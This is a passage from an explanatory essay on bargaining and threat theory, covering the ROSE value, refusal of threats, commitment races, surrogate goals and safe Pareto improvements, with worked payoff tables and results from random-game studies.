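Diffractor takes a player's fallback seriously only if it is the best response to what the other player would do if talks failed. Alice's advertisements do not qualify, because she would choose them only in the hope that Bob would pay her not to run them. Vendor 2's plan to go to the beach in the hot-dog example does qualify. One could therefore start from a pair of fallbacks that are best responses to each other and split the surplus equally, but many games have several such pairs, and it is unclear which to use.

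Diffractor then proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". One player goes first and commits to an action, then pays the second player just enough to give up their favourite response for the one that is best for the pair. She chooses the action that leaves her with the most after this payment. The second player guarantees her that amount if she moves to the best outcome overall, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is each player's average over the two possible orders.

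If vendor 1 goes first, she commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn 100 dollars by joining her there, so she pays it 20 dollars to go to the airport, where it earns 80, and keeps 80 of her own 100. Vendor 2 then proposes the best arrangement, worth 240 dollars in total, gives her 80 and keeps 160. If vendor 2 goes first, it commits to the beach, where vendor 1 could earn 50 dollars by joining it. It pays her 10 dollars to go to the airport, where she earns 40, and keeps 190. Averaged over the two orders, vendor 1 gets 65 dollars and vendor 2 gets 175, compared with coco values of 95 and 145.

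Let M1 and M2 be the amounts players 1 and 2 can keep by going first, here 80 and 190. Player 1 receives (V + M1 − M2)/2. This is Nash's formula with M1 and M2 in place of the threat payoffs, which removes the reward for destruction. Suppose vendor 1 gets a button that destroys 60 dollars of vendor 2's profit at no cost to herself. Pressing it lowers the pair's total by 60, and also lowers the amount vendor 2 can earn from its best response by 60. M1 is the difference between these two amounts, so it stays at 80.

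| What vendor 1 can do | Vendor 1's coco value | Vendor 1's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 95 | 65 |
| Destroy 60 dollars of vendor 2's profit | 125 | 65 |
| Destroy 200 dollars of vendor 2's profit | 195 | 65 |
| Destroy 60 dollars, only if vendor 2 goes to the beach | 125 | 75 |
| Destroy 200 dollars, only if vendor 2 goes to the beach | 130 | 75 |

The last two rows show a gap that Diffractor acknowledges. The protection covers only harm that falls on the target whatever it does, but most real threats depend on the target's choice. If vendor 1 sets a trap at the beach, vendor 2 prefers to go to the airport, so vendor 1 no longer has to pay it to go there. She gains 10 dollars on average. A bigger trap would not increase her gain, so she has no reason to keep making her threats more destructive.

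The ROSE value also guarantees that the players reach the highest total payoff, that each gets at least what it could secure alone, and that neither gets more than its best payoff without side payments. Some of its results look unfair. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or bin it, while the customer's only possible action is to pay him. The baker gets one cent, so to recover the cost of his flour he has to agree on a price before he bakes. The theory is also less complete when players cannot pay each other, because some bargaining problems then have several ROSE solutions.

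### Why threateners might carry on

The case for refusal assumes that people make threats because they gain from them, that they believe Bob will refuse, and that they adapt to his policy. If all of this holds, they don't threaten him, and he loses nothing by refusing.

Some threateners profit even when the target refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that a mafia member may gain respect by carrying out a threat, although the effect on reputation will probably hurt the threatener in most cases. Hostage-takers may also want publicity or martyrdom. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, analysed when a government would want to commit in advance never to negotiate with them. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), such a policy works only if terrorists gain solely from successful negotiations, the pledge is credible, information is complete and the government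 spends enough on security to foil attacks. The paper describes all four assumptions as suspect.

Bob must also be able to recognise a threat. A lender that repossesses houses after missed payments does so to recover its money, so a borrower who treats the warning as extortion and ignores it will lose his house. In the Astral Codex Ten message, Yudkowsky says that a clear case of a threat is an act that hurts both sides, compared with what they would have done had they never heard of each other. He was discussing Muslim voters in Michigan who planned to back Donald Trump to punish the Democrats, though they expected Trump to be worse for them. He grants that the general concept of a threat still lacks a solid theoretical basis.

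A policy of refusing threats is hard to make credible because it is most tempting to abandon when the danger is greatest. If Alice has a 50% chance of following through, Bob can pay 40 dollars or refuse and lose 100 on average. Anyone who thinks he will give in has good reason to threaten him. *Terrorism and game theory* suggests that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment to keep it from breaking its promise to refuse.

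Partial refusal is even harder to demonstrate, because a single rejection does not reveal the probability of refusing. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a responder who has only imperfect evidence of how much the other side has claimed. When the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant can see this evidence, but deterrence may be impossible if it is private.

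The deepest dispute is over whether threateners adapt. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents that rush to commit before they learn what others have done, because an agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adjust to it. If Alice has committed to running the advertisements after any refusal, regardless of Bob's policy, refusing costs him 200 dollars instead of 40. Refusing 29% of the time would still cost him 86 dollars on average.

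Samin answers that Bob should treat a threatener who has bound herself like any other threatener. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that came loose by itself, but if drivers also swerve for boulders that people push at them, people will push more boulders. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), objects that the threatener can reason in the same way. Bob ignores her commitment to avoid rewarding it, and she ignores his policy because she expects many targets to yield to an unconditional demand. They are then playing chicken again, each guessing what the other will do.

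The symmetry might break if, for example, targets banded together to refuse, although other factors may favour threateners. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid most catastrophic conflict. But he argues that a policy of fair demands solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or adapts to it, and AI systems with different histories may do neither.

Two agents that both refuse unfair demands can also fight each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each committed to punishing bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other regards any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying, so they go to war when they meet. Partial refusal would reduce the losses from this conflict but not eliminate them. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they deserve 6 of the 10 dollars. If Alice demands 6, Bob accepts just under two-thirds of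 the time because he thinks she deserves only 4, and together they lose an average of about 3.33 dollars.

Baumann suggests that Bob could limit the damage from failed deterrence by also giving a refusing agent a surrogate goal. But an agent that never yields gives Alice little reason to believe that it minds burned money, so she may keep threatening the advertisements.

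## Safe Pareto improvements: comparing designs without probabilities

To choose between refusing threats and adopting a surrogate goal, Bob needs to know how often Alice follows through, how often his agent would yield, and how many threateners a refusal deters. Alice may disagree with him about all of these, and both have reasons to misstate their beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to compare designs without these probabilities. For each outcome possible under the old design, one checks whether the new design would leave anyone worse off.

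### Better in every case

The table does this for three changes to Bob's agent. Bob's payoff comes first, then Alice's.

| What would have happened by default | Default | Burning money as a surrogate | Surrogate that raises the concession to 45 | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent yields | −40, +40 | −40, +40 | −45, +45 | 0, 0 or −200, −100 |
| It refuses, Alice backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
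| It refuses, Alice follows through | −200, −100 | 0, −100 | 0, −100 | −200, −100, or 0, 0 if deterred |

Burning money leaves neither of them worse off in any row and makes Bob better off in the last row. This makes it a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if Alice and the agent behave as they would have by default.

With the probabilities used earlier, the surrogate that raises the concession to 45 dollars is an ordinary Pareto improvement, because it lowers Bob's expected loss from 40 dollars to 31.50 and raises Alice's expected gain from 22 to 25.50. But it is not safe, because Bob pays 5 dollars more whenever his agent would have yielded anyway. If the agent would refuse less than one time in nine, the surrogate costs Bob more on average than it saves him. A policy of always refusing is also unsafe, if only because Alice gets nothing in cases where she would have received 40 dollars.

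The formal definition uses Π(G) for the outcome that the agents would reach in a game G, and u for what that outcome is worth to each of the original players. A new game G′ is an SPI on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty,

where the inequality must hold for every player. The SPI is strict if at least one player also has some chance of being better off. Nobody has to know what Π(G) is. It is enough to know how the outcomes of the two games correspond.

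An SPI also differs from an agreement on a fair split. Alice and Bob could have settled at 31 dollars, the Nash solution when default play is the disagreement point. But if Bob thought Alice had only a 5% chance of carrying out her threat, he would expect refusing to cost him only 10 dollars, so he would reject that settlement. He could still accept the surrogate, which leaves his agent free to refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a main attraction of SPIs, because even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on what is fair.

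### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country either demands the desert or refrains, and sends either an army or only its leader. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
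| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If two armed countries both make demands, they go to war. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country is better off with an army whatever the other does.

The two parliaments leave the decision to delegates whose judgement they trust. By default, they tell the delegates to do the best they can for their country. The delegates will raise armies, but the parliaments cannot predict who will demand the desert, and war is possible.

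The parliaments can instead tell their delegates to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to treat a pair of unarmed demands as if it were a war, worth −3 to each side. They could do this by paying the delegates on that scale. The delegates then face this game:

| | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, leader** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

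The numbers are the same as in the armed corner of the original game, so delegates who would have made an armed demand should now make an unarmed one, and those who would have refrained should still refrain. The countries' real payoffs change as follows.

| Choices (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | By default | Under the new instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | +4, +4 |
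| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | none |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | none |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | none |

Each parliament also needs protection against cheating, since a country that kept its army while the other disarmed would get 5. The instructions therefore apply only if the other parliament has issued matching ones. Otherwise the delegates make an armed demand. A parliament that cheats then gets at most 0, and it would get at least 0 from every outcome of the new game, so neither parliament gains by departing from the plan alone.

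If the countries agreed only to leave their armies at home and the payoffs stayed the same, both would demand the desert and get 1 each, because an unarmed demand beats refraining whatever the other side does. A country that would have got 2 by default would then be worse off. For both countries to keep their bargaining positions, their delegates have to fear an unarmed clash as much as a war.

### What the result assumes about the delegates

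Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions. One is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, which does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an action from the game does not change what they choose. This assumption reduces the Demand Game to the outcomes in which both sides are armed.

The prisoner's dilemma shows where this assumption can fail. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Cooperation is strictly dominated, so under the assumption both players defect. But players may cooperate if they expect to meet again, and delegates may cooperate if they can show each other a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. Removing the option to cooperate would then change the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the delegates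 play once and cannot make commitments of their own. This restriction is substantial because the ability to make commitments is one of the main reasons to worry about threats between AI systems.

The other assumption is that delegates play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if renaming the actions and changing the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs can turn one into the other. In rock–paper–scissors, calling rock "paper", paper "scissors" and scissors "rock" gives back the same game. If play had to follow every such renaming, delegates who would choose rock would also have to choose paper, which is impossible. The assumption therefore requires play to follow only one of the renamings. It doesn't matter which, because if the new game is a Pareto improvement in every outcome under one renaming, it is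 under all of them.

However, names can affect play. Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on an option because it stands out, even when its payoffs are no better. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game, so the assumption would apply only if one could translate the context too. This keeps the assumption defensible but makes it apply to fewer cases, since an army and a diplomatic visit differ in more than their payoffs.

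Equal payoffs in money may not be enough either. In Miettinen and colleagues' experiment, provokers escalated less often when a guaranteed payment replaced a lottery with the same average value. This replacement kept the game's structure the same in average money, but evidently changed it in terms of what the students cared about.

The assumptions do not require the delegates to play well, or even to reach an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who remove the dominated actions from a game, find the one page in a book that describes a game with the same structure, and follow the advice on that page. These delegates satisfy both assumptions however bad the advice is.

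### When only one side can commit

Both parliaments had to change their instructions, whereas Bob could adopt a surrogate goal on his own. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player has to change its delegate's goals and options. In their example, two people each own a robot, and the robots share a resource. Each robot chooses between two projects, but robot 1 can also steal from the resource, and robot 2 can also restrict access to it.

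Whatever robot 2 does, robot 1 does better by stealing, so by default robot 2 restricts access, and both work less efficiently. Each robot also has to guess which project the other will choose. Robot 1's owner can forbid her robot to steal and have it value each outcome without theft as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft. Robot 2 then has no reason to restrict access, and the choice of projects has the same structure as before.

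| Projects chosen (robot 1, robot 2) | By default | With robot 1's new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

If only robot 1's owner can commit, she could get 5 for certain by ordering her robot to work honestly on project 2 instead of using an SPI, because robot 2 would then do best to join it. But robot 2's owner would get 3, although he might have got 4 by default. He may resist out of anger or to protect his reputation, even if he cannot make elaborate commitments himself. He has no such reason to resist an SPI.

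### Promises that an observer can check

These designs require a delegate to follow goals that its principal does not share, and the other side must believe that it will. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies promises that an observer can verify afterwards from the players' actions. Courts could enforce such promises, or players could keep them to protect their reputations.

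The simplest kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In a version of the robot example without the choice of projects, theft and restricted access leave the owners with 1 and 2. If robot 1's owner promises that the robot won't steal, robot 2 stops restricting access and the owners get 4 each. But disarmament is not an SPI in the Demand Game, because it would leave the country that would have won worse off.

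Another kind of promise uses a token game. The players promise to translate the game's result into real actions, then make choices that mean nothing in themselves, such as writing a word on a slip of paper. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. By default, each claims only the disputed part, either with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Each gets 2 if both make announcements and −10 if both send their navies.

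The countries could also agree that one of them will control the full seaway, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. Their total of 7 is the highest available. If each expects to get nearly 5 by default, no single agreement can satisfy both. They can still agree to play this token game:

| Words on the two slips | Matching result by default | What the countries then do | Average payoffs |
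|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | Share control (20%) or give one country the full seaway (40% each) | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | Give the full seaway to the first country (2/3) or the second (1/3) | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | Give the full seaway to the second country (2/3) or the first (1/3) | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | Share control or go to war, on the toss of a coin | −4, −4 |

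Every average payoff equals 2 plus 0.6 times the default payoff, so the token game has the same structure as the default game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last row, with a 5/8 chance of war. These numbers do not fit their formula, but a 1/2 chance of war does.

The countries promise a war on the toss of a coin, perverse as that seems, because a collision must still harm them. They play the token game themselves, for their real stakes. If a collision were harmless, each would have more reason to write "navy", and one could no longer assume that they would choose as they would have by default.

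A token game with this structure also cannot raise the payoff from a collision above −4. The winner must still get at least 5, which leaves at most 2 of the total of 7 for the loser. The gap between winning and losing, which was 5 by default, can therefore shrink only to 3, or 0.6 of its original size. In the Demand Game, by contrast, the two countries' payoffs never add up to more than 2, and they already reach that total whenever they avoid war, so this kind of token game cannot make war any less damaging.

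Oesterheld and Conitzer's own token games avoid this limit because the principals can also tell their delegates how to value the tokens. In the Demand Game, the delegates could play with tokens for "demand" and "refrain", valued as in the armed corner. If both delegates played "demand", the parliaments would carry out mutual restraint instead. If lotteries over outcomes are possible, a strict SPI of this kind exists whenever default play has some chance of ending inefficiently.

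Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that players can do equally well without changing anybody's goals if they can prove to each other what they would have done by default. They can then promise to replace each wasteful outcome with a better one. The hard part is proving what they would have done. Renegotiation programs, a related design, build the replacement into the players' conditional commitments.

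### Comparing games through other games

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the method to anyone who can choose which game other people play. One of its examples compares three versions of chicken. Game A contains a dominated action, game B is A without that action, and game C is B with each payoff x replaced by 2x + 4. The players, Alice and Bob, should play A like B and B like C, so each outcome of A has a matching outcome in C. Because 2x + 4 is greater than x whenever x is above −4, C is better for both players if every payoff they could get in A is above −4.

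The person choosing the game doesn't have to care about both players equally. A friend of Alice could look for changes that are certain to help her, and a regulator could apply some other standard. The 2025 paper calls changes that are certain to meet the chosen standard "safe improvements". SPIs are the special case in which every player must do at least as well.

Linking comparisons like this can be difficult. With arbitrary assumptions about how outcomes correspond, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a few simple rules, such as joining two comparisons that share a game, are enough for most natural assumptions, including the two above. If the rules then fail to show that a game is a safe improvement, the assumptions do not imply that it is. Finding a suitable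 new game is a separate problem, and their earlier paper showed that it is also hard in general, even with two players.

### No size, and no verdict on mixed cases

In the Demand Game, each country's expected gain from the new instructions is 4 times the probability that both delegates would have demanded the desert. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands it one time in four, so the probability of war is 1/16 and each country gains 0.25 on average. If the delegates would always have clashed, each country gains 4, and if they never would have, neither gains anything. The comparison does not distinguish between these cases.

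Players also need probabilities to choose between SPIs. Suppose the delegates had another way to make an unarmed demand, and Aliceland would annex the desert peacefully if both used it. Aliceland would prefer an SPI built on this option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. In other games, one SPI might mostly improve the outcome of a clash while another mostly improves the remaining outcomes. A player who doesn't know how likely a clash is may not even know which one to ask for.

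Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side wants, as long as nobody could safely improve on it. The player is still no worse off than by default. But if each side insists on a different SPI, they have a new bargaining problem.

Insisting on safety can also rule out good deals. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, one player gets 4 and the other gets 0 by default. If each is equally likely to be the winner, they average 2 each. Another option gives them 3 each, but neither would choose it by default because the other could exploit it. An agreement to use that option would therefore gain each player 1 on average. No SPI can achieve any of this gain, because a player who would have received 4 must still receive 4, and no available outcome then gives the other more than 0. If both players are confident that the odds are even, they should take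 the unsafe agreement.

### Why start from the default?

Even a strict SPI shows only that one design beats the default, and Bob may have other options. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks why agents would choose the improved version of their default strategies over some alternative to both.

If refusing would deter half of all threats, for instance, Bob would lose less by refusing than with a perfect surrogate goal. The surrogate is still provably an SPI, but that gives him no reason to prefer it to refusing. Aliceland could likewise announce in advance that it will make an armed demand whatever happens. If Bobbesia backs down, Aliceland gets 2, the most it could get in the new game.

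Oesterheld and Conitzer start from the default, in which principals tell their delegates to do their best. They reason that principals delegate when they trust their delegates' judgement more than their own, so this is the first instruction principals would consider. This starting point is reasonable for a parliament that cannot work out how to play the game, but less reasonable for one that already has a firm view about when to give in.

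The new instructions in the Demand Game are an equilibrium, but that is a weak argument for them. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that if players can make their instructions depend on each other's, an equilibrium can support any feasible result that gives each player at least as much as its opponents could hold it to. In the Demand Game, one such result is giving the desert to Aliceland, for payoffs of 2 and 0.

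One proposed answer, which Oesterheld discusses as "decision factorization", is to split the decision into parts. Bob would first decide whether to adopt the surrogate goal and only then decide when to refuse. He could then have both the surrogate goal and a refusal policy, instead of having to choose between them. But the two decisions are not fully separate, because it is hard to believe that an agent that never yields has a surrogate goal.

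A more complete answer is to stop treating any strategy as the default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) defines an SPI as a change that leaves every player at least as well off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Aliceland could keep its armed demand and add a less destructive fallback in case Bobbesia also made an armed demand. The existence of a better strategy would then not be an objection to the SPI, because the players could apply the SPI to that strategy too. Each player would still have to want to add the fallback, which depends partly on whether it expects the other side to bargain harder as a result.

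## The size of the gains in randomly generated games

An SPI can help only in games that have one, and how common those games are and how much the players stand to gain are not clear from the definition. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured both on 350,000 random games. They also extended token games, in which players commit to translate a symbolic result into real actions. In the extended versions, players can destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell a contract to an outsider.

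### Burning and paying

A token game must keep the structure of the default game, so each player's new payoff has to be a positive multiple of the old one plus a constant. If one of the possible default outcomes is already efficient, both players' payoffs at that outcome must stay the same. Two such outcomes with different payoffs fix the multiple and the constant for both players, so no payoffs can change. Even one such outcome blocks a player's gains if that player's payoff there falls between their lowest and highest payoffs, because any change that raised the payoffs on one side of it would lower those on the other.

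Burning avoids part of this problem. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, player 2's payoffs must stay the same and only player 1's can rise. One default outcome has payoffs (4, 0) and must become (5, 0), but every combination of actions that gives player 1 that much also gives player 2 something. The players can reach (5, 0) by taking actions that give (5, 5), after which player 2 burns 5.

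If two players can burn utility, they have an SPI of this kind in two cases. In the first, none of the possible default outcomes is efficient. In the second, exactly one pair of default payoffs is efficient, and it gives the best default payoff to at least one player who could also have got less. If an ordinary token game offers no SPI, burning can help only one of the two players.

When players can pay each other, an SPI exists if every possible default outcome has a total payoff below the highest total in the game. An SPI also exists if some player gets the same payoff in every default outcome that reaches the highest total, provided that this is the player's best or worst default payoff and that the player's payoff is not the same in all default outcomes.

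Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of chicken in which player 2 can also concede, for payoffs of 8 and 0. Conceding is always worse for player 2 than swerving, so player 2 never concedes by default, but the players can make use of this option when payments are possible.

| Choices in the token game | Default payoffs | New payoffs | How the players reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
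| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. As in the dispute over the seaway, the players still have to accept some risk of a collision.

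Payments can help even if there is no unused action. Suppose player 2 cannot concede, and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when only she dares. That outcome now has the highest total payoff, 7, and is also her best. Her other payoffs can then move a fifth of the way towards 6, so she gets -6 instead of -9 in a crash, while player 2 gains nothing.

### Selling the crash

In both examples, the players deliberately destroy value to preserve their incentives. They cannot keep that value, but they could sell it to somebody else.

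In symmetric chicken, a player who dares alone gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare and crash. The payoffs total 6 in every outcome except a crash, so payments between the players cannot produce an SPI. A crash has a total of −18, which is 24 lower. The players therefore create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both choose "dare" in the token game. They sell it before they play and split the price equally. If both then choose "dare", they actually swerve, collect 3 each, and pay the holder 12 each. Each ends up with −9, the same as after a real crash, plus half the sale price.

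To value the contract, the buyer needs to know the chance of a crash. Suppose each player dares with probability p. The expected payoff is then 5 − 14p for daring and 3 − 2p for swerving. The two are equal at p = 1/6, which is the game's mixed equilibrium.

| Token choices | Probability | Default total | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | 1/36 | −18 | 24 |
| One dares | 10/36 | 6 | 0 |
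| Both swerve | 25/36 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | | 16/3 | 2/3 |

If the buyer pays the full 2/3, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game can produce. Each of them gains 1/3 whatever happens.

The chicken contract pays an amount equal to the joint loss from a crash, so its price equals the probability of a crash times that loss, which is the expected cost of conflict. Before the Iraq war, traders bought similar contracts called "Saddam Securities", which paid out only if Saddam Hussein was ousted. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, found that the price of these securities gave a plausible estimate of the probability of war. The payout did not depend on how destructive the war was, so they had to estimate its costs separately. They inferred from oil price movements that war would add about 10 dollars to the price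 of a barrel.

The price is a good estimate only if the buyer's beliefs are accurate. A buyer who thought a crash was twice as likely would pay 4/3, and one who wanted a margin for risk would pay less than 2/3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players could get the full expected value by auctioning the contract to several bidders with the same beliefs. The contract is safe only for the players, since the buyer is making an ordinary bet and can lose money.

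The estimate can also include gains that don't come from avoiding conflict. In the game where player 2 can concede, the highest total is 8, so a contract of this kind would add 2 to the total even when nobody crashed. Its overall gain would be 2.67, of which only 0.67 reflects the extra damage from crashes.

Selling the contract must not change how the players play, so three conditions must hold. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to play recklessly. The buyer, who profits from a crash, must be unable to influence the game. The players must also not draw conclusions about each other from the price. An escrow agent could keep the price secret until they have played, but then the estimate would come too late to help them bargain.

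For Alice's advertising threat, the contract would pay 300 dollars whenever she would have run the advertisements. At the 6% chance used earlier, the contract is worth 18 dollars, or 9 dollars each to Alice and Bob. Bob's expected loss falls from 40 dollars to 31, and Alice's expected gain rises from 22 dollars to 31. These amounts match the Nash settlement from default play, which Bob might have rejected if he thought Alice was bluffing. He has no such reason to reject the contract, because he gets his 9 dollars whether or not she was bluffing.

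If no outsider will estimate the probability of a crash, two pairs of players in separate disputes can swap contracts, so that each pair receives whatever the other would have wasted. This requires no estimates, but the gain is uncertain instead of fixed.

A willing buyer makes an SPI possible in almost all games, except those in which every possible default outcome already has the highest total payoff.

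### How often an SPI exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They removed strictly dominated actions until none were left, then looked for the SPI with the largest average gain in the players' total payoff, treating every remaining outcome as equally likely.

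The study compared token games with two alternatives. In the first, the players agree on a single outcome that is at least as good for both as anything they might get by default. In the second, they give their delegates new goals, as the parliaments did in the Demand Game. A variant of the second lets the delegates treat copies of the same action as different options.

The gains below are averages over all the games, apparently counting a game without an SPI as zero. The last column divides each average by the share of games that have an SPI. For scale, two random payoffs add up to 1 on average.

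| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Mean gain | Mean gain where an SPI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0.58 |
| Single outcome with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 | 0.51 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 | 0.46 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 | 0.33 |
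| New goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| New goals with copied actions | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0.64 |
| New goals with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0.44 |

Token games with payments do much better than any other method. They give an SPI in nearly half the games, and their mean gain is about three times as large. But in 33% of all games, they can benefit only one player. The other gains nothing by agreeing, and there is no safe way to pay her for her consent. If we count only SPIs that benefit both players, the lead over new goals with payments shrinks to about one percentage point.

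These one-sided cases are common because, in token games with payments, they arise whenever the outcome with the highest total is also one player's best outcome, even if no action is dominated. In a random n-by-n game, the probability of this is roughly 2.5/n for large n, or about 27% at 9 by 9 and 12% at 20 by 20.

Every other method in the table needs at least one dominated action, unless a single outcome is best for both players. Dominated actions quickly become rare as games grow. A bound in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) implies that at most 28% of 9-by-9 random games have an action dominated by another single action, and fewer than 0.1% of 20-by-20 games do. The percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on the range of game sizes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld say they chose the upper limit of 9 essentially arbitrarily.

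### A stronger assumption about the players

For the main results, the researchers assumed that players never choose an action if some other single action is always better. They also tried the stronger assumption that players never choose an action if a random mixture of other actions is always better on average. Suppose one action always gives a payoff of 1, and two others give 3 or 0 depending on the opponent's choice, with one giving 3 whenever the other gives 0. Neither of these two is always better than the first action, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average of 1.5 whatever the opponent does.

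Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that the stronger assumption raises the number of games with an SPI by 11.3% to 53.4% in relative terms, although their detailed results put the top of the range at 54.1%. The increase is smallest for token games with payments, where the share with an SPI rises from 46.3% to 51.6%, and largest for token games with burning, where it rises from 10.6% to 16.4%.

The stronger assumption doesn't help in every game. It may remove all the bad outcomes and leave only one outcome that is already the best for both players, so nothing is left to improve.

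People satisfy the stronger assumption less reliably. Alon and colleagues analysed an online experiment with random 3-by-3 games and found that participants were roughly twice as likely to choose a dominated action when only a mixture of actions dominated it. Participants also did worse when finding the right action took three or more rounds of elimination instead of one or two. Many of the SPIs that depend on long chains of elimination may therefore not be safe for human players. The experiment doesn't show whether AI agents reason more consistently.

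### Agreeing on which SPI to use

When a game has several SPIs, the players still have to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how hard this would be by treating the choice as a bargaining problem in which neither player gains if they fail to agree. They counted how often the two players' favourite SPIs differed, leaving out games in which only one player could gain. For the games in which the favourites differed, they calculated two ratios. The concession ratio is the share of a player's largest possible gain that the player still gets under the other's favourite SPI. The compromise ratio is the share each player gets, on average, at the Nash solution.

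| Method | Disputes, as a share of games where both can gain | Concession ratio | Compromise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outcome | 35% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Single outcome with payments | 53% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Token game | 39% | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Token game with burning | 39% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Token game with payments | 63% | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| New goals | 3% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| New goals with copied actions | 9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
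| New goals with payments | 61% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Payments make agreement harder because they let the players move gains from one to the other. If two people divide a sum of money, each one's favourite division leaves the other with nothing, and a compromise gives each half. The ratios for new goals with payments, 0.07 and 0.54, are close to these shares of zero and one half. Without payments, delegates with new goals have only a few combinations of actions to choose from, and one of these is usually best for both players.

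Three other standard solutions gave very similar results to the Nash solution, so the choice of solution matters little here. A bigger limitation is that the researchers assumed both players knew what each SPI was worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's value to a player depends on what that player privately expects to happen by default, so real disputes could be harder to settle.

### From random payoffs to threats

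Random games give every method the same test, which hand-picked examples cannot do. The comparison between methods also changed little when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. But the percentages are weak evidence of how often an SPI would be available to someone facing a threat.

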